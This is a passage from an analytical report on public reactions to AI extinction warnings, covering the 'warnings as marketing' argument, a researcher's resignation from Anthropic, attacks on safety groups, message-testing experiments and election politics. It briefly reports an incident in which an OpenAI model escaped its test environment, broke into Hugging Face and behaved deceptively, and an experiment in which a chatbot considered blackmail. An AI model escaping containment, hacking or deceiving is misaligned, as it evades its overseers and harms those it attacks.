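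Distrust doesn't stop most people from worrying, though many may have started worrying because of news about the summer's security breaches rather than anything Altman said.

### The argument that warnings are marketing

Commentators make the cynical case far more explicitly than the public does. In their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) write that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, "critics hear either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing." Even if critics do react this way, voters may not. Commentators' essays show what reasons a person could have for dismissing a warning and which explanations she might come across in the news, but they can't show how many people accept those explanations. Writers who cover AI know much more about the companies than Slingshot's respondents did, and they have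 an incentive to take strong positions.

The idea has a history outside the AI industry. In 2021, historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that repeats and inflates a technology's claimed power. He was writing mainly about academics and journalists who believed companies' boasts and turned them into warnings. Such critics may help promote a company they dislike.

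Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a similar argument about the AI industry in Undark after the extinction statement came out in 2023. By October 2026, Serazio (2026) had made the same argument in the business magazine Fortune, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Jones (2026) had also made it, in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, for Pull the Plug, a British group that organizes marches against AI.

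The argument assumes that a warning about AI's dangers implies that AI is powerful. As Serazio puts it, an AI that could end civilization "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." But dangerous things are not necessarily useful, since a virus can kill millions of people without being able to do any work for them. Denise, whose AI assistant makes up billing codes, could believe that AI is dangerous because it is unreliable. Still, the argument only requires customers and investors to infer that a dangerous AI is a capable one, and many of them may well do so.

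The next premise is that powerful technology attracts investors. Serazio points out that AI is extremely expensive and has a speculative business model, so companies hoping for trillion-dollar valuations need to be selling something extraordinary. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 is consistent with this. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that investors still valued the company at about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. However, American companies routinely list every serious risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The valuation shows that the warning didn't deter investors, but it isn't evidence that the warning attracted them.

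The last premise is that alarm gives the companies the politics they want, but critics disagree about whether the companies want burdensome rules or light ones, and the same warning can't get them both. Jones, like David Sacks, suspects the companies of seeking regulatory capture through rules that burden rivals. Calo suspected that they wanted to avoid costs altogether. He thought that "mitigating" a hypothetical extinction would require little more than vague white papers, workshops and donations, whereas dealing with biased systems, lost jobs and environmental damage would be expensive. He added that fear of such a powerful technology could lead American officials to go easy on the companies so that China doesn't get it first.

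In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, technology journalist Bode (2026) offers another version of the distraction argument, one that blames the press more than the companies. He argues that the agencies meant to protect the public no longer work, and that coverage of doomsday hides this deadlier problem. Researchers have run experiments to test whether talk of extinction really draws attention away from present harms.

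Serazio and Jones also differ over intent. Serazio writes that the warnings are part of the sell, "intentional or not", and that the risks can be real as well. He is describing the warnings' effect, which could occur even if everyone who gives them is sincere. Jones redefines criti-hype as exaggerated *self*-criticism that promotes the speaker's own technology, which makes it an accusation about motives. To support it, he would need evidence of what executives privately believe or intend. He lists failed predictions by technology leaders, from the end of spam to people on Mars, but these are only evidence that the leaders are often wrong.

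Jones still thinks that rogue AI could build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and he wants regulation. He complains that constant exaggeration leaves people unsure what to believe, which makes real dangers harder to address. He cites no survey to support this claim about the public, and Quinnipiac's figures suggest that most people remain worried. But his essay shows that a person can be thoroughly cynical about AI companies' warnings and still campaign against the companies.

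### Replies to the marketing argument

A company has little to gain from persuading people that its product should be illegal. Suppose a ban would destroy a company's entire value and could happen only if the company talked about its product's danger. If that talk makes investors value the company 5% more as long as no ban comes, the company gains on average only if the resulting chance of a ban is below about 4.8%.

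Warnings therefore work as marketing only if they impress people without moving them to act. In September 2026, AI executives had reasons to expect either action or inaction, so planning the warnings as advertising would have been a large risk. President Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown despite warnings from Altman and Amodei, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). But VandeHei and Allen reported that the companies were panicking about losing control of the politics as both parties rushed to slow or stop AI before the election. Even Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who strongly favors racing China, said that guardrails were needed.

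The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in The Obsolete Newsletter in late 2024 that if talk of extinction sold AI, the heads of the biggest technology companies should all have been talking about it. He found that Musk was the only one who said explicitly that AI could end humanity. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, had grown about eightfold in value in two years, while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared AI to a microwave oven. In 2015, Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but by 2024, with OpenAI much closer to profitability, he had published an essay about AI's future that didn't mention extinction.

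Lovely's comparison is less decisive than it seems, because Nvidia sells chips that customers already want, whereas a young AI laboratory has to persuade investors to pay for something that doesn't exist yet. One reader replied to Lovely that Altman's record fits a man who played up the danger to win funding, then played it down once safety got in the way of profit. Altman returned to loud warnings in September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering share sales, which seems to support that reading. But OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so his warnings could also have been sincere.

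Many of the people who warn about extinction have no AI company to promote. Yoshua Bengio is an academic, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and has criticized its safety practices. Their independence is a good answer to Jones, who accuses people giving these warnings of promoting themselves, but not to Vinsel, since even an independent critic can inflate a company's claims.

A self-serving claim can be true. A roofer profits from telling you that your roof leaks, but you can check the roof yourself. Lovely argues that conflicts of interest don't discredit a warning and that people should judge it on the evidence. Calo believed that most of the signatories he knew were sincere, but he judged the risk to be low because he saw no obvious path from the AI of 2023 to a system that people couldn't contain. Bode is also skeptical and says that there is no evidence for the claim. These disagreements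 are about AI, so learning more about anyone's motives wouldn't resolve them.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced on X that he had resigned. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that both companies were racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He claimed that executives, if anything, choose their words in the press to sound sensible (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, 2026).

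The warning cost him money, which should make it more persuasive than an executive's. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. The company went public about ten weeks after he resigned. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so a cynic could say that he profits from making AI in general sound powerful, but his posts also suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would hardly help OpenAI's investors.

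*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

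These replies may explain why the resignation attracted so much attention, as the technology blogger paddo argues in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, while the safety researcher Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6 million. The recent security breaches probably added to the attention. Views don't measure belief, however. The post received about 790,000 likes, fewer than one for every 200 views, and people also share posts they find ridiculous.

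Critics dismissed Coxon for several reasons. Bode described the worried researchers as overpaid young men who "got spooked by their own card tricks". He also accused Coxon of claiming that software would gain human-level awareness, but Coxon's posts warn of systems that can hack anything and acquire real power, neither of which requires awareness. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had made the public anxious without saying what anyone should do, though Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, which is at least a partial answer.

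Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher who has long worked on building AGI, accepts in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon is sincere, but argues that he was an activist before he worked on advanced AI. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change how politics works. A year later he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from a foundation that funds work on AI risk, though Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is online gossip. The timing of the announcement also suggests that Coxon planned it. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting him 18 minutes before his posts went up, which paddo regards as normal for anyone leaving a company with a message.

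If Goertzel is right, the resignation was not marketing for Anthropic, because a committed activist would not have wanted to help the company sell its shares. But his account also makes the resignation weaker evidence of danger. A researcher who becomes frightened only after joining an AI company has probably seen something frightening there, but one who was already frightened might have left anyway. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he feared what pressure to race would make it do. His sacrifice is therefore good evidence that he believes the warning, but much weaker evidence that he knows something the public doesn't.

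Amodei's agreement is easier to doubt because he gave up less by agreeing. In an essay published four days after the resignation, he called for the industry to slow its pace, but wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called his proposals relatively toothless and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models.

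Slingshot's respondents noticed this contradiction in Musk, and Coxon himself offered an explanation that doesn't require anyone to be lying. He wrote that Anthropic's people understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first. A company that really feared AI might keep building it for that reason, but one that only pretended to fear it would also keep building, and would probably give the same reason. Outsiders therefore can't learn much about Amodei's sincerity from the fact that Anthropic keeps building AI.

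Coxon's conduct since September has been harder to explain as advertising. Nolan reports that Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day the company went public. They were demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI without human direction.

### Accusations against the safety groups

Opponents of regulation direct the same suspicion at the campaigners. David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Industry-backed super PACs accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that will favor Anthropic. Two of the safety movement's most influential donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, do have financial ties to Anthropic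 as early investors.

Other critics focus on ideology. Wang's *INVESTIGATION* (2026), published in The Stanford Review, alleges that effective altruists ran a premeditated campaign to win public support for a slowdown. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Forlini reports that the Department of War has posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety experts to the researchers who used to advise social media companies on disinformation, and calls them partisans who pose as neutral. It singles out METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as Anthropic's favorite evaluator.

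The charge that safety groups serve Anthropic is more plausible for some of the groups' proposals than for others. Amodei has asked leading AI companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to their models. A law requiring this would create work for organizations like METR, and a company that already cooperates with evaluators could comply more easily than its rivals. A ban on recursive self-improvement would hurt Anthropic and its shareholders. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

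Kokotajlo denies that safety advocates raise the alarm in order to help AI companies. But he told the Inquirer that there is a real risk of many of them being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much. He shares part of Sacks's suspicion, but Sacks thinks the ties to Anthropic produce too much regulation, while Kokotajlo fears they will produce too little.

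Safety groups also advertise, and some of their methods resemble the ones that make people suspicious of companies. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on online content about AI safety. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, had little success at first with one about an experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail. He then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. A viewer who learned this might trust the next warning less. But accepting sponsorship doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with the sponsor. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, says he still leans toward thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

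Sacks's claim that such campaigns created the public's hostility to AI has little support. The Seismic Foundation's own research found that people ranked extinction lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. If safety groups had mainly caused the hostility, extinction, the danger they talk about most, should have ranked higher.

The accusers have financial interests too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups want AI left unregulated and so have been amplifying the attacks on people who warn about it. He grants that safety groups are well funded and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that money on both sides has polarized the field, with policymakers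 either embracing AI safety or pushing back against it while civil rights get too little attention.

The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini suggests that anti-AI sentiment has grown since Trump officials began to criticize effective altruism, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A single poll can't establish that sentiment grew or that the criticism had anything to do with it, but most Americans evidently thought the danger was real.

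## What message experiments found

Surveys show that many people both distrust AI companies and worry about catastrophe, but not whether those people would worry more if someone other than an executive had warned them. Experiments can answer such questions by giving people different messages and comparing their reactions. Campaigners, pollsters and academics have run several on AI, but most varied the subject of the message and few varied the speaker, so they provide more evidence about diversion than about discounting.

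### Executives' warnings and a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on executives' warnings, drawn from focus groups. The research firm met with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July and again in August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages raise or lower their approval.

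The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and behaved deceptively. The story persuaded both groups. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

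The conservatives' reaction in July looks like discounting, but distrust of companies doesn't explain it well. Gallup found that Republicans trust businesses' use of AI more than other Americans do, so if distrust made people reject the warnings, liberals should have rejected them more often. Conservatives may have disliked these particular men, expected the warnings to lead to an argument for regulation, or wanted evidence. Engagious reports that they suspected "fearmongering", which is a complaint about motives, and felt that the danger was "conjecture", which is a complaint about proof. The incident answered both complaints, because the model made by Altman's company had actually hacked someone, and people could believe this without trusting Altman since the story embarrasses him.

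However, this was not a controlled comparison, because Engagious made other changes to the script between the rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because AI users didn't think they were getting dumber, with a claim that AI is dehumanizing. In the August script, it also acknowledged that AI danger sounds like science fiction, which may have preempted that objection. Engagious does not disclose how many people took part, whether anyone attended both rounds or who paid for the research. To isolate the effect of the incident, it would have had to randomly assign people to scripts that differed only in the passage about it.

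In July, participants backed six specific safeguards whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centers.

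If this result holds up, campaigners don't need to convince people that AI could cause extinction before asking them to support testing. But turning a dial requires no commitment, and the participants had just heard a list of problems with AI.

Doubts about government differed by ideology. Conservatives mistrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" as a concept. Some conservative men worried that rules would restrain the United States but not China, and most of those men favored a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or officials to enforce them incompetently. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Such doubts are consistent with the resignation effect, although liberals were still receptive to the specific measures.

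### Which promises persuade

Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants disbelieved many of its claims about rapid gains in health, longevity, food production and the economy. They did not expect AI to solve its own energy problem or to be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. AI companies make similar promises. But Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for safeguards, and a company's speechwriter might have written a better optimistic script.

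A British experiment tested benefit claims more rigorously. For Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), the polling firm FocalData surveyed 2,004 adults early in the year. It randomly assigned them to read one of five arguments for AI, each about 150 words long, or nothing. It then asked whether they supported the increasing use of AI in Britain. Of those who read nothing, 45% did.

| Argument | Supported more use of AI after reading it | Found it believable |
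|---|---|---|
| AI will revolutionize public services | 56% | 64% |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52% | 57% |
| AI will make Britain a global success story | 48% | 56% |
| AI can make us all better off | 46% | 43% |
| AI can be developed and used safely and responsibly | 45% | 63% |

Of the five arguments, the promise that AI can make everyone better off is the closest to a typical benefit claim, and it was the least believable. Only the argument about public services made a statistically significant difference. Each group had about 330 people, so the gap between any two groups has a standard error of about 4 points, and the 7-point rise for the everyday life argument may be due to chance.

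People who liked the public-services argument most often mentioned shorter waits in the National Health Service (NHS) and less paperwork for its staff. The NHS treats everyone, mostly without charge, so British readers had less reason to wonder who would benefit. The same argument might do worse in the United States, where a faster hospital could still send a patient a large bill.

Teneo sells communications advice, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that good communication will determine AI's future. It surveyed 502 British technology professionals, and only about one in five correctly guessed which argument would work best on the public, roughly the same as picking at random.

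### Which dangers people say would make them act

Readers found Teneo's argument about safety highly believable, but it didn't raise support at all. This is a reason to be cautious about tests that only ask people which message they prefer, including the best-known test of AI risk messages.

The Seismic Foundation ran that test on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Everyone answered 15 questions and saw each message a little over three times on average. A message scored well if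 people often picked it as the most compelling and seldom as the least.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last. Most demographic groups ranked it last or second to last, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

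Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which can also kill millions of people, appealed especially to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so the low score for existential risk doesn't apply to every warning of catastrophe. Three messages are also a small sample for a theme, and a single line about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real" lowered the overall score for mental health. The test also took place nine months before the incident that so alarmed Engagious' participants.

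MaxDiff measures relative preference. Suppose Denise would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages, while her neighbor never signs anything. If both find the messages about jobs the most compelling and those about extinction the least, they will give identical answers. Seismic's test had no control group and didn't ask anyone to sign a petition, so it can't show whether talking about jobs or extinction mobilizes people.

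Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives, but they concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Their focus groups also cast doubt on job loss as a theme. Participants cared deeply about losing work but rarely saw it as political, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

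Seismic campaigns for public action on AI, and one of the paper's four authors works for Blue State, a campaign agency, so they have an interest in finding a theme that works. They still want to prevent catastrophe, and they argue that anger over AI's effects on jobs or children could produce laws on testing, audits and liability that would also reduce larger dangers. They admit that such a campaign might stall after winning something narrower, such as age limits for chatbots.

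Extinction also came last in a British trial with a stronger design. Social Change Lab ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 adults, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

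The index has probably been rescaled, since the top theme scores exactly 100, so people were not necessarily seven times as willing to act on the environment as on extinction. The post may also be unreliable on details. Its author writes that Seismic found concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite the same Seismic research, describe that concern as steady at around 60%. Social Change Lab, like Seismic, was looking for ways to get people to act, and titled its funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

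Jobs finished far behind the environment in Britain. Seismic's American test did not include an environmental theme, so a different list might have produced a different winner there. Extinction is the only theme that did badly in both countries.

### Whether one danger crowds out another

These rankings don't show whether thinking about one danger makes people care less about another. Critics such as Ryan Calo and Karl Bode argue that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI or weak regulation already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

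Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a few opening lines. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, or how large its impact would be.

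The headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. People still considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

The effect on concern about immediate harms was less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
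|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Each number is the difference between people who read about catastrophe and people who read nothing. Only the drop of 0.42 suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, they could expect three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 remained clearly significant, and the drop of 0.42 narrowly missed the threshold. They reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

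Participants rated each danger separately, however, so they never had to choose between them as officials do. A legislative committee that holds a hearing on extinction has one less day for biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of AI's risks, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Calo's argument was mostly about companies and officials, so these results do not refute it.

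The opposite effect, diversion, would draw attention from catastrophe to present harms. An experiment on AI's environmental impact gives a hint about whether this happens. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a text about AI's environmental benefits, a text about its electricity use and carbon emissions, or no text. On a scale from −100 to 100, the unfavorable text lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points and of its effect on humanity in general by about 10 points.

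Learning about one present harm made people more pessimistic about AI as a whole, the opposite of what diversion predicts. The favorable text raised people's view of AI's effect on the environment by about 21 points but did not significantly change their view of its effect on humanity. However, "humanity in general" is much vaguer than extinction, and Brodeur and colleagues did not ask which problem people wanted the government to deal with first.

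### Campaign videos about AI and jobs

Between January 2025 and March 2026, Blue Rose Research tested more than 1,000 social-media-style videos in survey experiments to measure how much each one increased support for Democrats. Videos in a category it calls "AI-specific populism" increased support more than videos on other topics.

The example it published begins by saying that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. It accuses big corporations of planning to fire everyone and keep the profits. It then promises anyone who loses a job to AI a new one, income protection up to $250,000, and guaranteed health care and housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires.

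ITIF objects that the 75% figure has no credible empirical basis, and accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation". The script does not name anyone who made the projection. The projection is extreme even compared with the executive's forecast in Slingshot Strategies' survey, since that forecast covered only half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

A false claim can still change votes, so ITIF's objection doesn't refute Blue Rose's measurement. The objection does limit what campaigners can learn from the result, because an honest script might be less effective. The promises of free health care and a guaranteed income could also account for much of the effect, since many voters would welcome them whether or not they had heard of AI. To find out how much anger at AI companies contributes, Blue Rose would have to test the same plan with and without the companies as the villain.

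The script doesn't mention testing AI models or preventing catastrophe. If videos like this win elections, distrust of AI companies will have helped the party that made the videos, but not necessarily the people who want safety laws. The videos could divert voters from safety laws, but only if those voters would otherwise have pressed for them.

### An audience that came to listen

Most of these tests used a headline, a sentence or a short script about catastrophe. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people at Harvard University heard more than an hour of argument about it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another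 13 minutes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded, they gave a median estimate of 50% before the event and 70% after it.

The change in the median makes the shift look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved up by one range. The average estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Newcomers changed the most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimates and none lowering them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

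This audience was unusual in that 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement before Soares spoke, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. There was no control group. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed. Those who stayed may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who is also one of the two people reporting the results.

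The event does suggest that a long argument about extinction can persuade newcomers who are interested enough to attend. This is compatible with Seismic's finding, since people can come to believe in a danger without wanting to sign anything. Soares has no AI company to promote, but it is unclear whether his independence helped him persuade the audience, because no executive gave the same talk to another audience for comparison.

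A pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach* reported a much larger effect from much less effort. After about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, 79% of participants said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Unlike Kestin and Soares, who asked the same question twice, the pilot relied on participants to describe their own change of mind, which tends to encourage people to say what the researcher hopes to hear.

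### Whether the speaker matters

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the sources Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody. But people who say they trust a source may not respond any differently to its messages.

Brodeur and colleagues tested whether the source of a message matters by attributing their environmental texts to either a scientist or a journalist, and found little difference. The unfavorable text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a journalist. Of the many outcomes they measured, the source significantly affected only people's interest in AI-enabled refrigerators, and with so many comparisons, one such result could easily be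 due to chance.

This is consistent with the older research on credibility. Hovland and Weiss compared Robert Oppenheimer with *Pravda*, which their students had good reason to distrust. Brodeur and colleagues compared a scientist with a journalist reporting scientists' findings, which is a weaker contrast. Neither the scientist nor the journalist had an AI product to sell, and the subject was energy use rather than catastrophe.

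*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for AI. This suggests that scientists could make a benefit claim more persuasive, but not that they would do so better than an executive.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI experts read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software pioneer Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Each of the three men made his own argument in his own style, so a difference in readers' reactions could come from the text as easily as from the author. This makes it hard to use the experiment to compare an academic with a former employee as speakers, a comparison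 campaigners would want to make.

The closest design is an experiment in China that Zhang (2026) describes in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* In April 2026, 635 adults each spent 40 seconds reading a mock social media post about a risk from AI. Zhang randomly varied the source among AI companies, scientists, governments, traditional media, popular science commentators and an AI, then measured how credible people found the post and how much they feared AI. She published the data and design but not the findings. With two types of risk and six sources, only about 53 people saw each combination, so the experiment could reliably detect only large differences.

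No published experiment appears to have compared how Americans respond to the same warning of catastrophe from an AI executive and from an independent expert. The best available sign that executives make poor messengers is the reaction of Engagious' conservatives in July, but there was no comparison group.

### How to separate discounting from diversion

An experiment could measure both effects if it varied people's distrust as well as the speaker. Researchers would give half the participants a true story that reflects badly on an AI company, such as OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement, and the other half a neutral story about the same company. Each participant would then see the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk attributed to Sam Altman, the same statement attributed to Yoshua Bengio, or no warning. Both men signed the statement, so the researchers would not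 have to deceive anyone.

Afterwards, participants would say how serious they consider the danger of catastrophe. They could also send their member of Congress one message, about either testing AI models for catastrophic dangers, protecting jobs or lowering electricity bills. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) also measured a real action in their experiment on AI and jobs, which had 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy. One outcome was whether people signed petitions on Change.org.

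Suppose that after the neutral story, 50% of people who read no warning consider catastrophe a serious danger, compared with 58% of those who read Altman's warning and 60% of those who read Bengio's. If distrust makes people discount warnings, the unflattering story should weaken Altman's warning more than Bengio's. If Altman's figure falls to 51% and the other two stay the same, distrust has reduced the effect of his warning from 8 points to 1, and the gap between the speakers has grown from 2 points to 9. If Bengio's figure also falls to 51%, people are discounting warnings from outside the industry too.

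Diversion would show up among people who read no warning. For example, after reading the unflattering story, they might be as convinced as before that catastrophe is a serious danger, but the share who write to Congress about it might fall from 20% to 12% while the share who write about jobs rises. Discounting couldn't explain that result, because these people had no speaker to discount. If more people sent nothing, that would suggest resignation, and more letters about testing would support the demand effect.

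Altman and Bengio differ in fame and personality as well as occupation, so the researchers would do better to use several executives and several academics. They would need about 1,600 people in each of the six groups, or more than 9,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point change in the gap between speakers. Adding a former employee and a government official would raise the total to nearly 16,000. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people for their three experiments, so at least the smaller version is practical.

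## What happened in elections, local disputes and legislation

Most Americans want more AI regulation, but politicians have little reason to act on that opinion unless it could change how people vote. In early 2026, AI ranked 29th in importance among the 39 issues that Blue Rose Research tracked, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

### How much AI matters to voters

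AI was still far from the top of voters' concerns in October. When a New York Times/Siena poll let people name any issue, fewer than 0.5% said AI or data centers mattered most to their vote, which put the subject joint 19th, while 22% named the economy. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that 3% of voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll picked AI as the country's most important problem, more than picked education. The polls used different questions, so they don't show whether AI climbed further during the year.

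Even 3% could matter in a very close race. If those voters split two to one for the Democrat instead of evenly, the Democrat's margin grows by 1 percentage point. Brad Carson, who leads the pro-safety network Public First, argues that politics is "about stitching together intense voters", even when they are few. Hashim and colleagues compare AI with abortion and gun safety, which have swung elections even though most voters don't rank either among their top five issues. But campaigns on those issues have had decades to organize supporters, and each can usually count on one party's support.

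AI can also affect a vote without being the voter's main issue. A voter might tell a pollster that she is voting on the economy when she means her electricity bill, which she blames on a data center.

Campaigns seem to have thought that many voters were like her. In almost half of the key House battlegrounds, the Democrats' House campaign committee included AI and data centers in the messages it posted online for outside groups to use. The committee focused on Republicans who had voted for tax breaks for data center developers. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, just ahead of crime. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a count of more than 130 federal and governors' races in which Democrats ran ads against the technology industry or data centers. Republicans used the issue too. A super PAC backed by President Trump attacked Democrats over their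 ties to data centers, and Florida's attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

Catastrophe came up less often. In one Montana ad, the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction, but Hashim and colleagues treat it as a surprise among ads about tax breaks and similar themes.

### Opinion on data centers

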